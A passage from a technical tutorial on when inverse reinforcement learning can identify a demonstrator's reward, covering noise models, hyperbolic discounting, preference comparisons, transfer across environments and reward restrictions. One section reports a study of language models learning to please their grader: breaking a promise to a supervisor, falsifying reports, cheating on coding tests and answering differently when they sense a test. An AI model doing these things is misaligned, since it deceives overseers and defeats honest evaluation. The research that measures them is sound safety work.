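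The observer must also have the right formula for the noise, but doesn't necessarily need to know its scale, α. Doubling both α and the reward leaves an MCE demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know α also can't determine the reward's scale, which is harmless. The wrong formula can do more damage. In the example with ten interchangeable actions, an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would prefer the wrong room.

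Even the right formula doesn't explain why the demonstrator's behaviour varies. In the dynamic discrete choice models that economists use, the agent makes no mistakes. At each step, every action comes with a random bonus that only the agent can see, and the agent takes the action with the highest total value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that if these bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution with mean 0 and scale 1, the agent behaves exactly like an MCE demonstrator with α = 1, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two.

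This makes no difference for imitation, but it does for a learner that optimises the inferred reward. In the example where the demonstrator stays 90% of the time, the learner would always stay. If the demonstrator moved the other 10% of the time out of a taste for variety or by mistake, the learner may be improving on the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator moved for a good reason that the observer couldn't see, the learner will stay when it should move.

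### Demonstrators that discount differently

Everything so far has assumed exponential discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. The weight is then 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

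Their example is a person who can go home or buy a gym membership for a reward of −1. A member can go home or exercise, which has a reward of −16 but leads to a benefit of 30 on the next step. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the weights of the first three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the start the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

and the person prefers it to going home. After they have bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they prefer to go home. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every case.

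Because of these reversals, "optimal" has no single meaning for this person. Skalse and Abate define three possibilities:

- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent makes a new plan at every step without expecting to change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

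With exponential discounting, all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimality. Skalse and Abate construct a noisy version of each by putting the matching action values into the Boltzmann formula. They prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, the policy again determines these values up to a constant in each state. But a change to the reward that preserves the agent's behaviour can now alter which policy is optimal under exponential discounting.

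One of Skalse and Abate's proofs shows how to build such a reward. Let d(t) be the weight the demonstrator gives to a reward t steps away. They add x to one option's immediate reward and x/d(t) to a reward that the other option gives t steps later. The demonstrator weights the later addition by d(t), so both options improve by x and its behaviour doesn't change. An agent with a different discount function weights the later addition differently, so a large enough x of the right sign can reverse its choice.

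The same method works on the gym. Suppose the person already has a membership, so the only choice is whether to exercise. All three kinds of agent then behave alike. Since d(1) is 1/2, the construction adds x to the reward for going home and 2x to the later benefit. Setting x = −15 gives:

| Reward | Go home | Exercise | Later benefit | Gain from exercising, hyperbolic | Gain from exercising, γ = 0.9 |
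|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −16 | 30 | −1 | 11 |
| Altered | −15 | −16 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With β = 1, the person goes home 73% of the time under either reward. Under the original reward, they pass up a large benefit because they are impatient, while under the altered one, exercise has no benefit. A learner with γ = 0.9 would exercise under the original reward and go home under the altered one, but no amount of data on this choice could show which reward is right.

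Skalse and Abate prove that, unless d(1) = γ, such an alternative exists for every reward in every task of limited length where the agent can influence which states it reaches before the end. With γ = 0.5, the two kinds of discounting give the same weight to rewards one step away, so this construction can't reverse the choice in the gym. They give different weights to rewards two steps away (1/3 and 1/4), and any such difference is enough in some environment. The results cover only tasks of limited length because hyperbolic returns can otherwise be infinite. Staying in room B forever would yield 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

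Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL can't generally identify the correct policy for people who discount in this way, where "correct" means optimal under exponential discounting. The problem doesn't arise if the goal is only to predict how the same person will behave in the same environment.

Exponential discounting can cause the same uncertainty if the demonstrator and learner have different discount factors. An exponential demonstrator with γ = 0.5 would behave identically in the table, and a learner with γ = 0.9 would be just as uncertain. The learner could resolve this by adopting the demonstrator's discount factor, because all consistent rewards would then give the same optimal policy. But a hyperbolic demonstrator's preferences change over time, so someone has to decide which of them the learner should satisfy.

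### Noisy comparisons of trajectories

Comparing trajectories can distinguish the two rewards that explain staying 90% of the time. Suppose a judge compares staying in A forever with staying in B forever. The returns are equal under the reward with v = (0, 0), but staying in B returns 2 more under the reward with v = (0, 2).

Skalse and colleagues model a noisy judge with the same kind of formula as a noisy demonstrator. If G is the return of a trajectory, the judge prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 with probability

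exp(βG₂) / ( exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂) ).

With β = 1, the judge prefers B 50% of the time under the first reward and 88% of the time under the second.

If the judge can compare fragments of any length, these probabilities determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The observer only has to compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the judge prefers the step with probability p, its reward is

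R = (1/β) log( p / (1 − p) ).

Under the true reward, the judge prefers a step in room B to nothing 73% of the time, which gives R = 1. No free numbers remain, but the judge has to decide whether one step is better than nothing, which is an odd question.

More natural comparisons use whole trajectories that start in one of the agent's possible starting states. These comparisons determine how much any two returns differ, but not the returns themselves. They can't rule out shaping by a Φ that has the same value in every starting state, or changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions. For example, if every trajectory starts in A, the judge can't distinguish the true reward from its shaped version with Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(B) = 0.

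### Why a judge without noise reveals less

A judge who never makes a mistake always prefers the trajectory with the higher return, whether the difference is large or small. These preferences reveal the order of the returns but usually not how far apart they are. The order is enough to identify the best trajectory in a deterministic environment, but it may not be when outcomes are random.

Suppose a learner must choose once between a sure reward of 1 and a fair coin toss that yields either a prize worth 3 or nothing. The toss is worth 1.5 on average, so it is the better choice. A noiseless judge prefers the prize to the sure reward, and the sure reward to nothing. The judge would give the same answers if the prize were worth only 1.5, but the toss would then be worth 0.75 on average and the sure reward would be better. Someone who wants the learner to avoid the toss can therefore set the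 prize to 1.5 without contradicting any of the judge's comparisons.

A noisy judge with β = 1 would prevent this. Such a judge prefers the prize to the sure reward 88% of the time if the prize is worth 3, and 62% if it is worth 1.5.

How much a noiseless judge reveals depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of fragments never determine the reward's scale. In some environments, the comparisons also stay the same under any change that preserves the order of single-transition rewards and keeps zero rewards at zero. In others, a tie provides more information. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and an environment has one state and two actions, worth 1 and 1.5. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the same as taking the second once. If the judge reports this tie, we learn that the second reward is 1.5 times the first.

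Gambles are another way to measure distances without noise. An observer can ask the judge whether a sure reward of 1 is better than an even chance of the prize. Skalse and colleagues use von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory to show that noiseless preferences between such gambles determine every return up to a positive factor and an added constant.

| Evidence | What remains free | Fixes the optimal policy in the same environment? |
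|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes, in reachable states |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries | As in the row above, and the scale | Yes, in reachable states |
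| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible transitions, sometimes much more | Not always, if outcomes are random |

The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the exact form of the noise, and on the judge comparing each pair many times. Suppose the judge instead gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, regardless of how much the two options differ in value. The judge chooses the prize over the sure reward 90% of the time, whether the prize is worth 3 or 1.5, so the observer again learns only the order. An observer who wrongly assumed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would treat the 90% as a measure of the difference in value and infer a prize of 3.2 in both cases.

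## What observations from several environments can and cannot reveal

A noisy demonstrator's policy determines which policies are optimal in the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator. But people often infer a reward in one environment and use it in another, for example when they train a robot in simulation and then run it in the real world. Two rewards that agree on everything in the first environment can disagree completely in the second.

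### A reward that fits and then fails

Suppose an observer learns the true reward of the two rooms, except that the learned reward is −20 for choosing "move" in A and remaining there. The door always works while the observer is watching, so this transition never happens.

After deployment, the door jams on 10% of attempts to leave A. The expected reward for trying to leave falls to 0.1 × (−20) = −2. An agent that tries once gets −2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = −1.1, while staying in A yields 0. The learner therefore stays in A forever and gets a true return of 0, when it could have got 0.95. Any reward below −9 for the jammed door has the same effect.

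Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any true reward, any old and new transition probabilities, and any choice of a number L(s,a) for each state and action. It shows that some S'-redistribution of the true reward explains all behaviour in the old environment exactly as well as the true reward does, but has the expected value L(s,a) in the new environment for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed.

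For a single state-action pair, the unknown rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations. Their average under the old probabilities must equal the true R(s,a), and their average under the new probabilities must equal L(s,a). Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

If the transition probabilities of every state-action pair have changed, setting L to 0 for any target policy's actions and to −1 for all others therefore makes that policy optimal in the new environment.

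Smaller changes in the environment require larger rewards to produce the same drop in expected reward. If the door jammed on 11% of attempts before deployment and 10% afterwards, lowering the expected reward from 0 to −2 would require a reward of 178 for a jam and −22 for getting through. Capping the size of rewards would therefore limit the damage from small changes, but the theorem assumes no cap.

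The theorem applies to any data source that can be computed from action values, including all three standard behavioural models. To learn about the reward for a jam, the observer has to see the demonstrator in an environment where the door jams. If an optimal demonstrator still tries to leave A there, the reward for a jam can't be below −9.

### Why shaping stops cancelling

Restricting rewards to depend only on the state and action rules out S'-redistribution. The reward is still determined only up to potential shaping, and this ambiguity also causes problems in a new environment.

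The shaping terms cancel even in a new environment, as long as the agent receives the term for the state it reaches. But an observer who writes the reward as R(s,a) averages the term over the next states of the old environment. This average doesn't change when the same action leads to different states in the new environment, so the terms may no longer cancel.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this geometrically. In a given environment, the shaping changes to R(s,a) form a subspace, which consists of all functions of the form

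Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′).

Since P appears in the formula, each environment has its own subspace. A change to the reward within the first environment's subspace leaves the best policy there the same, but it can alter the best policy in the second.

The arrival reward, written as R(s,a), is an example. Suppose a fault reverses the two actions, so that "stay" takes the agent to the other room and "move" keeps it where it is. Under the true reward, the agent should now choose "stay" in A and "move" in B. Under the arrival reward, it still chooses "move" in A and "stay" in B, because only those actions give a reward. It ends up in A permanently, and its true return is one unit lower than the best possible from either room.

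Both rooms have the same value under this reward, so where an action leads doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent repeats the demonstrator's actions in every environment, as a copy of the policy would.

The fault also gives the observer new evidence, because a demonstrator with the true reward would change its actions when the fault appeared, while one with the averaged arrival reward would not.

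### Recovering the reward from two environments

The MCE demonstrator that stays 90% of the time in both rooms might like the rooms equally or prefer B. The table shows how often it would stay in each room under either reward if someone changed its discount factor or locked the door so that "move" had no effect.

| Environment | Likes both rooms: in A | Likes both rooms: in B | Prefers B: in A | Prefers B: in B |
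|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Same rooms, γ = 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 51% | 99% |
| Locked door, γ = 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 96% | 77% |

Either change distinguishes the two rewards. With the door locked, both actions lead to the same place, so the demonstrator's choice depends only on the immediate rewards. If it stays in A 96% of the time, the immediate reward for staying is 3.2 higher than for moving. With the door open, the total advantage of staying was only 2.2, so being in B rather than A on the next step must be worth 1, or 2 before discounting. Putting these values into the formula for an MCE demonstrator's reward gives the reward up to an added constant.

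Cao and colleagues call the separation of immediate rewards from future ones the fundamental challenge of IRL. Their Theorem 2 gives a general condition for when two environments are enough. One demonstrator has policy π, soft values v, discount factor γ and transition probabilities T. Another has the same reward but π̃, ṽ, γ̃ and T̃. Each policy determines the reward except for the soft values, so setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives

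v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] − ṽ(s) + γ̃ Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] = α log( π̃(a|s) / π(a|s) )

for every state and action, where Ẽ averages over T̃. The observer knows the right-hand side and has to solve for v and ṽ. Any two solutions differ by functions w and w̃ with

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for all s and a.

Constant functions always satisfy this equation, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change either policy. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if at least one function in every solution is constant. The observer then knows v or ṽ up to a constant, and therefore the reward up to a constant. So at most one reward fits both demonstrators, up to an added constant (Theorem 2).

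In the two rooms, any two different discount factors meet this condition. Let D be w(B) − w(A), and let D̃ be the same difference for w̃. Subtracting the equation for staying in A from the one for staying in B gives (1 − γ)D = (1 − γ̃)D̃. Comparing the two actions in A gives γD = γ̃D̃. Adding these equations gives D = D̃, so γD = γ̃D. Since γ and γ̃ differ, D must be 0, so w and w̃ are both constant.

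Finding that no reward fits can expose a false assumption. Suppose the demonstrator hates jammed doors and the door jams only in the second environment. Its expected reward for trying to leave A then differs between the environments, and no single R(s,a) explains both policies. The observer would learn that the reward depends on what happens after the action.

However, it may be hard to find two demonstrators with the same reward but different patience. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) suggests watching one demonstrator while its environment changes over time, as happens constantly in economics and finance. This still assumes that the demonstrator's reward stays the same.

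### A test that a computer can run

Cao and colleagues' condition refers to all possible functions w and w̃, which makes it awkward to check. Rolland and colleagues turn it into a calculation. For each action a, they write two matrices side by side,

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ],

where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities for a in the two environments. They then stack these rows for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. Its 2|S| columns correspond to the unknown soft values in the two environments, and the missing 1 is the added constant that no policy can reveal.

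If only the discount factor changes, it is enough to stack the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, and the stacked matrix must have rank |S| − 1. In the two rooms, the difference between "stay" and "move" has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required.

Some rewards remain hidden no matter how many environments the observer sees. Suppose a lamp switches on and off at random, whatever the agent does. The agent may prefer the lamp on, but this preference can't affect its choices because no choice affects the lamp. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous and prove that it always prevents full identification of the reward. Models of real decisions often treat weather, customer demand and stock prices as exogenous.

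Uncertainty about how much the agent likes the lamp matters only if the agent can control the lamp, so Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker condition for transfer to one particular third environment. Every reward that fits the first two demonstrators leads to a policy that is optimal in the third environment, with the entropy bonus included, exactly when watching a demonstrator there would reveal nothing new about the reward. They check this by adding the third environment to the matrix, which introduces |S| more unknown values. The rank must also rise by |S|, so that the number of free directions stays the same.

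They tested both conditions in several simulated environments:

| Environment | States | What differed between demonstrators | Rank found | Rank needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 18 | Transition probabilities | 35 | 35 | Identified in all 100 trials |
| Grid | 100 | Share of random moves, 20% or 40% | 199 | 199 | Identified |
| Investment model | 400 | Volatility, 0.02 or 0.04 | 552 | 799 | Not identified, but transfers to 0.6 |
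| Investment model, three features | 400 | Volatility | 803 | 803 | Identified exactly |

In the investment model, a firm decides how much capital to buy while its productivity fluctuates for reasons beyond its control. The full reward is therefore not identifiable, but a reward learned at low volatility still gives the right policy when volatility is at least 15 times higher. In the last row, Rolland and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment. No combination of these three features is constant, so the assumption also removes the uncertainty about an added constant.

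Rolland and colleagues also tested a 400-state grid in which a random wind pushes the agent around. The reward never became identifiable, but each additional demonstrator with a different wind pattern revealed more about it until there were four. Demonstrators beyond the fourth revealed nothing new, and the reward learned from four transferred to any other wind pattern. The researchers conjecture that the number four is connected with the number of wind directions.

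### When the environments are too similar

The rank condition is either met or not, so it doesn't show how close the observer is to failure. In the two rooms, the condition would be met if one door always worked and the other jammed once in a million attempts. But nobody could estimate the demonstrator's policies accurately enough to use such a tiny difference.

Rolland and colleagues address part of this problem. If the observer has estimated each transition matrix to within ε, the condition is certain to hold for the true matrices when

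σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where σ is the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix built from the estimates. Observing the two rooms with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 gives σ = 0.33, so errors of up to 0.18 are acceptable. If the discount factor is always 0.5 and the doors jam 10% of the time in the second environment, σ is only 0.023, and so is the largest acceptable error.

Errors in the demonstrators' policies also matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states in which the demonstrator gets a reward of 1 per step in the second state and 0 in the first. In one environment, both actions have the same effect. In another, one action makes the first state more likely by a small amount β, but only if the agent is already there. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. Yet the negative of the true reward, which favors the first state, explains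 the demonstrator's policy perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second.

With β = 0.01 and their discount factor of 0.9, the second demonstrator chooses this action in the first state 49.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% under the negative reward. An observer would need about 50,000 visits to that state before the difference reached two standard errors. In a third environment where actions have large effects, a learner with the negative reward would seek out the state that the demonstrators wanted to avoid.

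Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by the principal angles between their shaping subspaces. Principal angles generalise the angle between two lines. The smallest is always zero here, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The next one shows how nearly the subspaces share another direction. For the original two rooms compared with three altered versions, all with γ = 0.5, it is:

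| Change to both rooms | Second principal angle |
|---|---|
| Doors jam 10% of the time | 1.2° |
| Doors are locked | 27° |
| The two actions are reversed | 53° |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee that the learned reward transfers to any transition probabilities with a small loss if the environments differ enough by this measure and the reward makes both demonstrators nearly optimal. With one demonstrator, they can guarantee transfer only to environments close to the original. Transfer to arbitrary environments is so demanding because, as their earlier work shows, the observer must identify a reward up to a constant for it to transfer perfectly to a set of transition probabilities that can vary in every direction.

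### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who controls the environment can choose changes that reveal more about the reward. Amin and Singh studied this problem for optimal demonstrators, whose choices reveal only which option is better, and for rewards that depend only on the state. They separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability comes from the choice of units and from constant rewards, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental unidentifiability remains when the environments tried so far haven't forced the agent to make choices that would distinguish the candidate rewards.

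For example, an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x might receive a reward only at x, or it might also receive one at a square y on the way. An experimenter can move the walls so that x is far away and y is nearby. If the agent then goes to y, there is a reward at y too, and the distances at which the agent switches from x to y show how large that reward is.

With complete control over the transitions, an experimenter can learn the rewards of d states to within ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a number of experiments that grows only as log(d/ε). The method has two stages:

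1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in the state it is in or move to the other one in the pair. Its choices show which state in each pair has the higher reward. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state after about log₂ d experiments, and a similar contest finds the worst.
2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds after each answer, halving the range of possible rewards every time.

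Each experiment tests all the states at once, so estimating the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01 takes only about 20 experiments. Suppose there were a third room, C, with a reward of 0.3. The agent would not give up C for a 25% chance of B and a 75% chance of A, but it would for even odds. C's reward must therefore be between 0.25 and 0.5, and the next gamble would offer a 37.5% chance of B.

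Experimenters can usually choose only from a limited set of environments. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of possible rewards, whatever the agent does. If the best strategy eliminates a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume after at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

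They tested their approach on mazes of 100 squares, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They first used Ng and Russell's linear programme to try to recover the rewards from a single maze. Even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best penalty setting, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

Amin and Singh continued this work with Nan Jiang in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). According to Cao and colleagues, the two papers show that observing a demonstrator in suitably chosen environments identifies a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant.

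The choice of environment also matters for noisy demonstrators, because demonstrations take time and money. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight or position is easy but every demonstration needs a skilled operator. In each round, the paper's learner picks an environment from a fixed list and receives a batch of demonstrations from an MCE expert.

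To choose well, the learner has to know how much each environment would reveal about the reward. Villin and colleagues measure this by how much the expert's policy there would change if the reward changed slightly. The policy does not respond to changes that amount to shaping or that affect only unreachable states. The learner picks the environment where the expert's policy depends most on the aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations covered least. These aspects are also the most likely to cause mistakes when the learner uses the reward it has inferred in that environment.

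The response depends on the expert's reward, which the learner doesn't know yet, so the learner first cycles through all the environments until it has a rough estimate of that reward. After n rounds, the largest loss in any listed environment shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. In environments outside the list, some loss may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects, because the listed environments may all fail to reveal the relevant part of the reward.

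In experiments, this method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. One alternative was an earlier method by Buening and co-workers, which also designs environments adaptively but has no such guarantee. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the weight of the entropy bonus. If the learner does not know this weight, the guarantees include an additional error.

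### Changing beliefs instead of transitions

Language models raise a similar problem. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both possibilities predict the same outputs.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two explanations by changing what the model believes about the grader. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders prefer one style of Python code and users prefer another, and these preferences are reversed in the other copy's documents. They then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare how often each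 style appears. If the model follows the grader, its style will change with the grader's supposed preference.

The documents have to include someone whose preferences conflict with the grader's. If they described only the grader's preference, a model that acts to please users might treat that preference as the users' own, as happened in early tests. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because models sometimes identified such prompts as tests and chose the answer an evaluator seemed to want.

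To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. This explanation is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users, but it makes failures of the method hard to tell apart from failures of the training.

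They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased during training, while its preferences among the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

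| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late model's 9% looks like honesty, and someone who tested the model only under that belief would have had little reason to think otherwise. The same difference between early and late training appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

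Højmark and colleagues also examined models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in coding style between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the grader's favour. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

These experiments show whose preferences a model follows on particular tasks, but they don't recover a reward function or show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Both kinds of model would respond to the invented documents the same way. Telling them apart would require a situation in which the grader's approval no longer helps with the other goal.

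## How restricting the reward class blocks or allows a construction

An observer who can't watch the demonstrator in a second environment can instead make an assumption about the form of the reward. Some assumptions prevent any reward from making the target policy uniquely optimal. Suppose the reward in the two rooms may depend only on the room, and the target policy is to stay in both. At each step the agent chooses only which room to be in next, so staying in A is optimal only if r(A) ≥ r(B), and staying in B only if r(B) ≥ r(A). The two rewards must then be equal, which makes every other policy optimal too. If the reward may also depend on the action, a reward of 0 for staying and −1 for moving makes the target uniquely optimal.

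The same assumption can make up for missing demonstrations. If an optimal demonstrator starts in B and stays there, then r(B) > r(A), unless the demonstrator is indifferent. Moving must then be the better action in A, even though the demonstrator was never observed there. The earlier reward of 0.6 for staying in A fitted these demonstrations, but the assumption rules it out because it differs from the reward for leaving A.

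### State-action rewards and limits on size

The mildest restriction is to let the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state. It blocks no target in the environment where the observer watches the demonstrator, because the three-step recipe already produces rewards of this form. It does rule out S'-redistribution, so one can no longer assign a large penalty to a transition that never happens. Skalse and Abate note that earlier analyses assumed rewards that don't depend on the next state, and so missed the ambiguity that S'-redistribution creates.

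Shaping remains possible, and it can mislead a learner in a new environment. For example, applying Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −20 to the true reward gives 0 for staying in A, −10 for leaving A, 11 for staying in B and 21 for leaving B. As long as the door works, a mistake in either room still lowers the return by 0.5. If the door out of A jams on 10% of attempts, trying to leave is worth −10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 22 = −0.1, which is less than the 0 from staying, so the learner stays in A forever.

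A limit on the size of rewards would prevent this. Keeping the learner in A requires Φ(B) to be −18 or lower, so the highest and lowest rewards must differ by at least 28. For an optimal demonstrator in a single environment, a size limit alone has no effect, because scaling a reward down doesn't change its optimal policies. The limit matters for an MCE demonstrator with a known α, because the demonstrator's behaviour fixes the scale of the reward.

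Knowing the range of the rewards tells an observer more about the MCE demonstrator that stays 90% of the time in both rooms. Let D be the soft value of B minus that of A, which the observer can't infer from behaviour alone. For D between 0 and 4.4, staying in B has the highest reward and leaving A has the lowest, and they differ by 2.2 + D. If the observer knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 3, then D is at most 0.8 and, by symmetry, at least −0.8. This rules out the earlier reward with D = 2, but the demonstrator could still slightly prefer either room. If all rewards had to lie between 0 and 2, none would fit, because the highest and lowest differ by at least 2.2.

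### State-only rewards

State-only rewards usually remove the freedom to shape as well. Suppose that two state-only rewards, r and r′, both explain an MCE demonstrator's policy. They can differ only by shaping, so for some function f,

r′(s) − r(s) = γ E[f(s′)] − f(s) for every action.

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of f on the next step can't depend on it either. In the two rooms, the agent can choose which room to be in next, so f must be the same in both, and r and r′ differ only by a constant.

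Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this argument to larger environments. They call two states linked if both can follow the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. They prove that if all states are linked and the true reward depends only on the state, then any state-only reward that explains the demonstrator is correct up to a constant, and so gives the right policy under any transition probabilities. They also prove that a reward that is not state-only cannot give the right policy under all transition probabilities.

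Cao and colleagues object that links alone may not be enough, because the condition leaves the role of the agent's actions unclear. If the next room were random whatever the agent did, either room could follow each room, but the agent's choices would not show which room it preferred. Under their own condition, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected value on the next step never depends on the agent's action. When transitions are deterministic, this reduces to requiring all states to be linked. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that links are not enough, and replaces them with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix.

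Fu and colleagues built the restriction into an algorithm called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's, using a score of the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h absorbs the shaping, and g is the reward that the observer keeps. In random environments with 16 states, the method recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, the method recovered a shaped reward instead, and optimizing that reward in a new environment did little better than acting at random.

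They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled two of its legs. With the damaged body, a learner using the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one using the true reward and −59 for a copy of the original policy. However, the restriction lowered performance when nothing changed. On the Half-Cheetah running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840, though the gap was much smaller on the three other tasks.

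### Rewards that stay the same until a deadline

If a task lasts a fixed number of steps, an MCE demonstrator's policy changes as the deadline approaches. These changes are as useful as observations from several environments if the reward is known to stay the same, but they provide no new information if the reward may also change at every step, because each step's reward can then be chosen separately.

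The demonstrator that stays 90% of the time without a deadline might like both rooms equally, or it might prefer B. In the first case, it would also stay 90% of the time at every step before a deadline. In the second, with α = 1 and γ = 0.5, it would behave as follows:

| Steps left | Stays in A | Stays in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 77% |
| 2 | 93% | 86% |
| 3 | 91% | 89% |
| No deadline | 90% | 90% |

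On the last step, the destination no longer matters, just as when the door was locked, so the difference between the last two rows of choices before the deadline shows how much the demonstrator values being in B for one more step. This evidence is convincing only if the demonstrator plans with the deadline in mind. Even then, the two rewards can be distinguished only from the last few steps of each episode.

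*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when this method succeeds in deterministic environments. If every episode starts in the same state and α = 1, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. An observer can therefore calculate the difference between two trajectories' returns from their relative frequency. Each difference gives a linear equation in the unknown rewards, and with enough different trajectories, the observer can solve for all the rewards up to a constant.

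Kim and colleagues prove that if every state-action pair can be reached from every other, a long enough deadline provides these trajectories exactly when the environment is aperiodic. An environment is aperiodic if no number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A single state where the agent can remain is enough to ensure this, so they advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences from its path through a maze to make sure the mouse can stand still.

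Otherwise, the reward may not be identifiable. In a periodic version of the two rooms, for example, the agent must choose at each step between two doors that both lead to the other room. All trajectories of the same length from the same starting room then visit A at the same steps. Adding 5 to every reward in A raises all their returns by the same amount, so the demonstrator behaves the same way however much it likes A.

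Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions under two conditions. Full access requires that every state be possible on the last step before the deadline. For full action-rank, each fixed sequence of actions gives a list of the discounted time the agent spends in each state, and there must be as many linearly independent lists as there are states. With two steps starting in A, the times in A and B are (1.5, 0) if the agent stays first and (1, 0.5) if it moves first. These lists are independent, so two steps are enough to identify the reward. If the next room were random, both lists would be (1.25, 0.25) and the condition would fail.

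The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the deadline. Four actions and 15 steps give about 268 million sequences. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by writing the equations for all steps as one matrix and computing which changes to the reward leave the policy the same. The computing time then grows only polynomially. If adding a constant is the only such change, the reward is identifiable.

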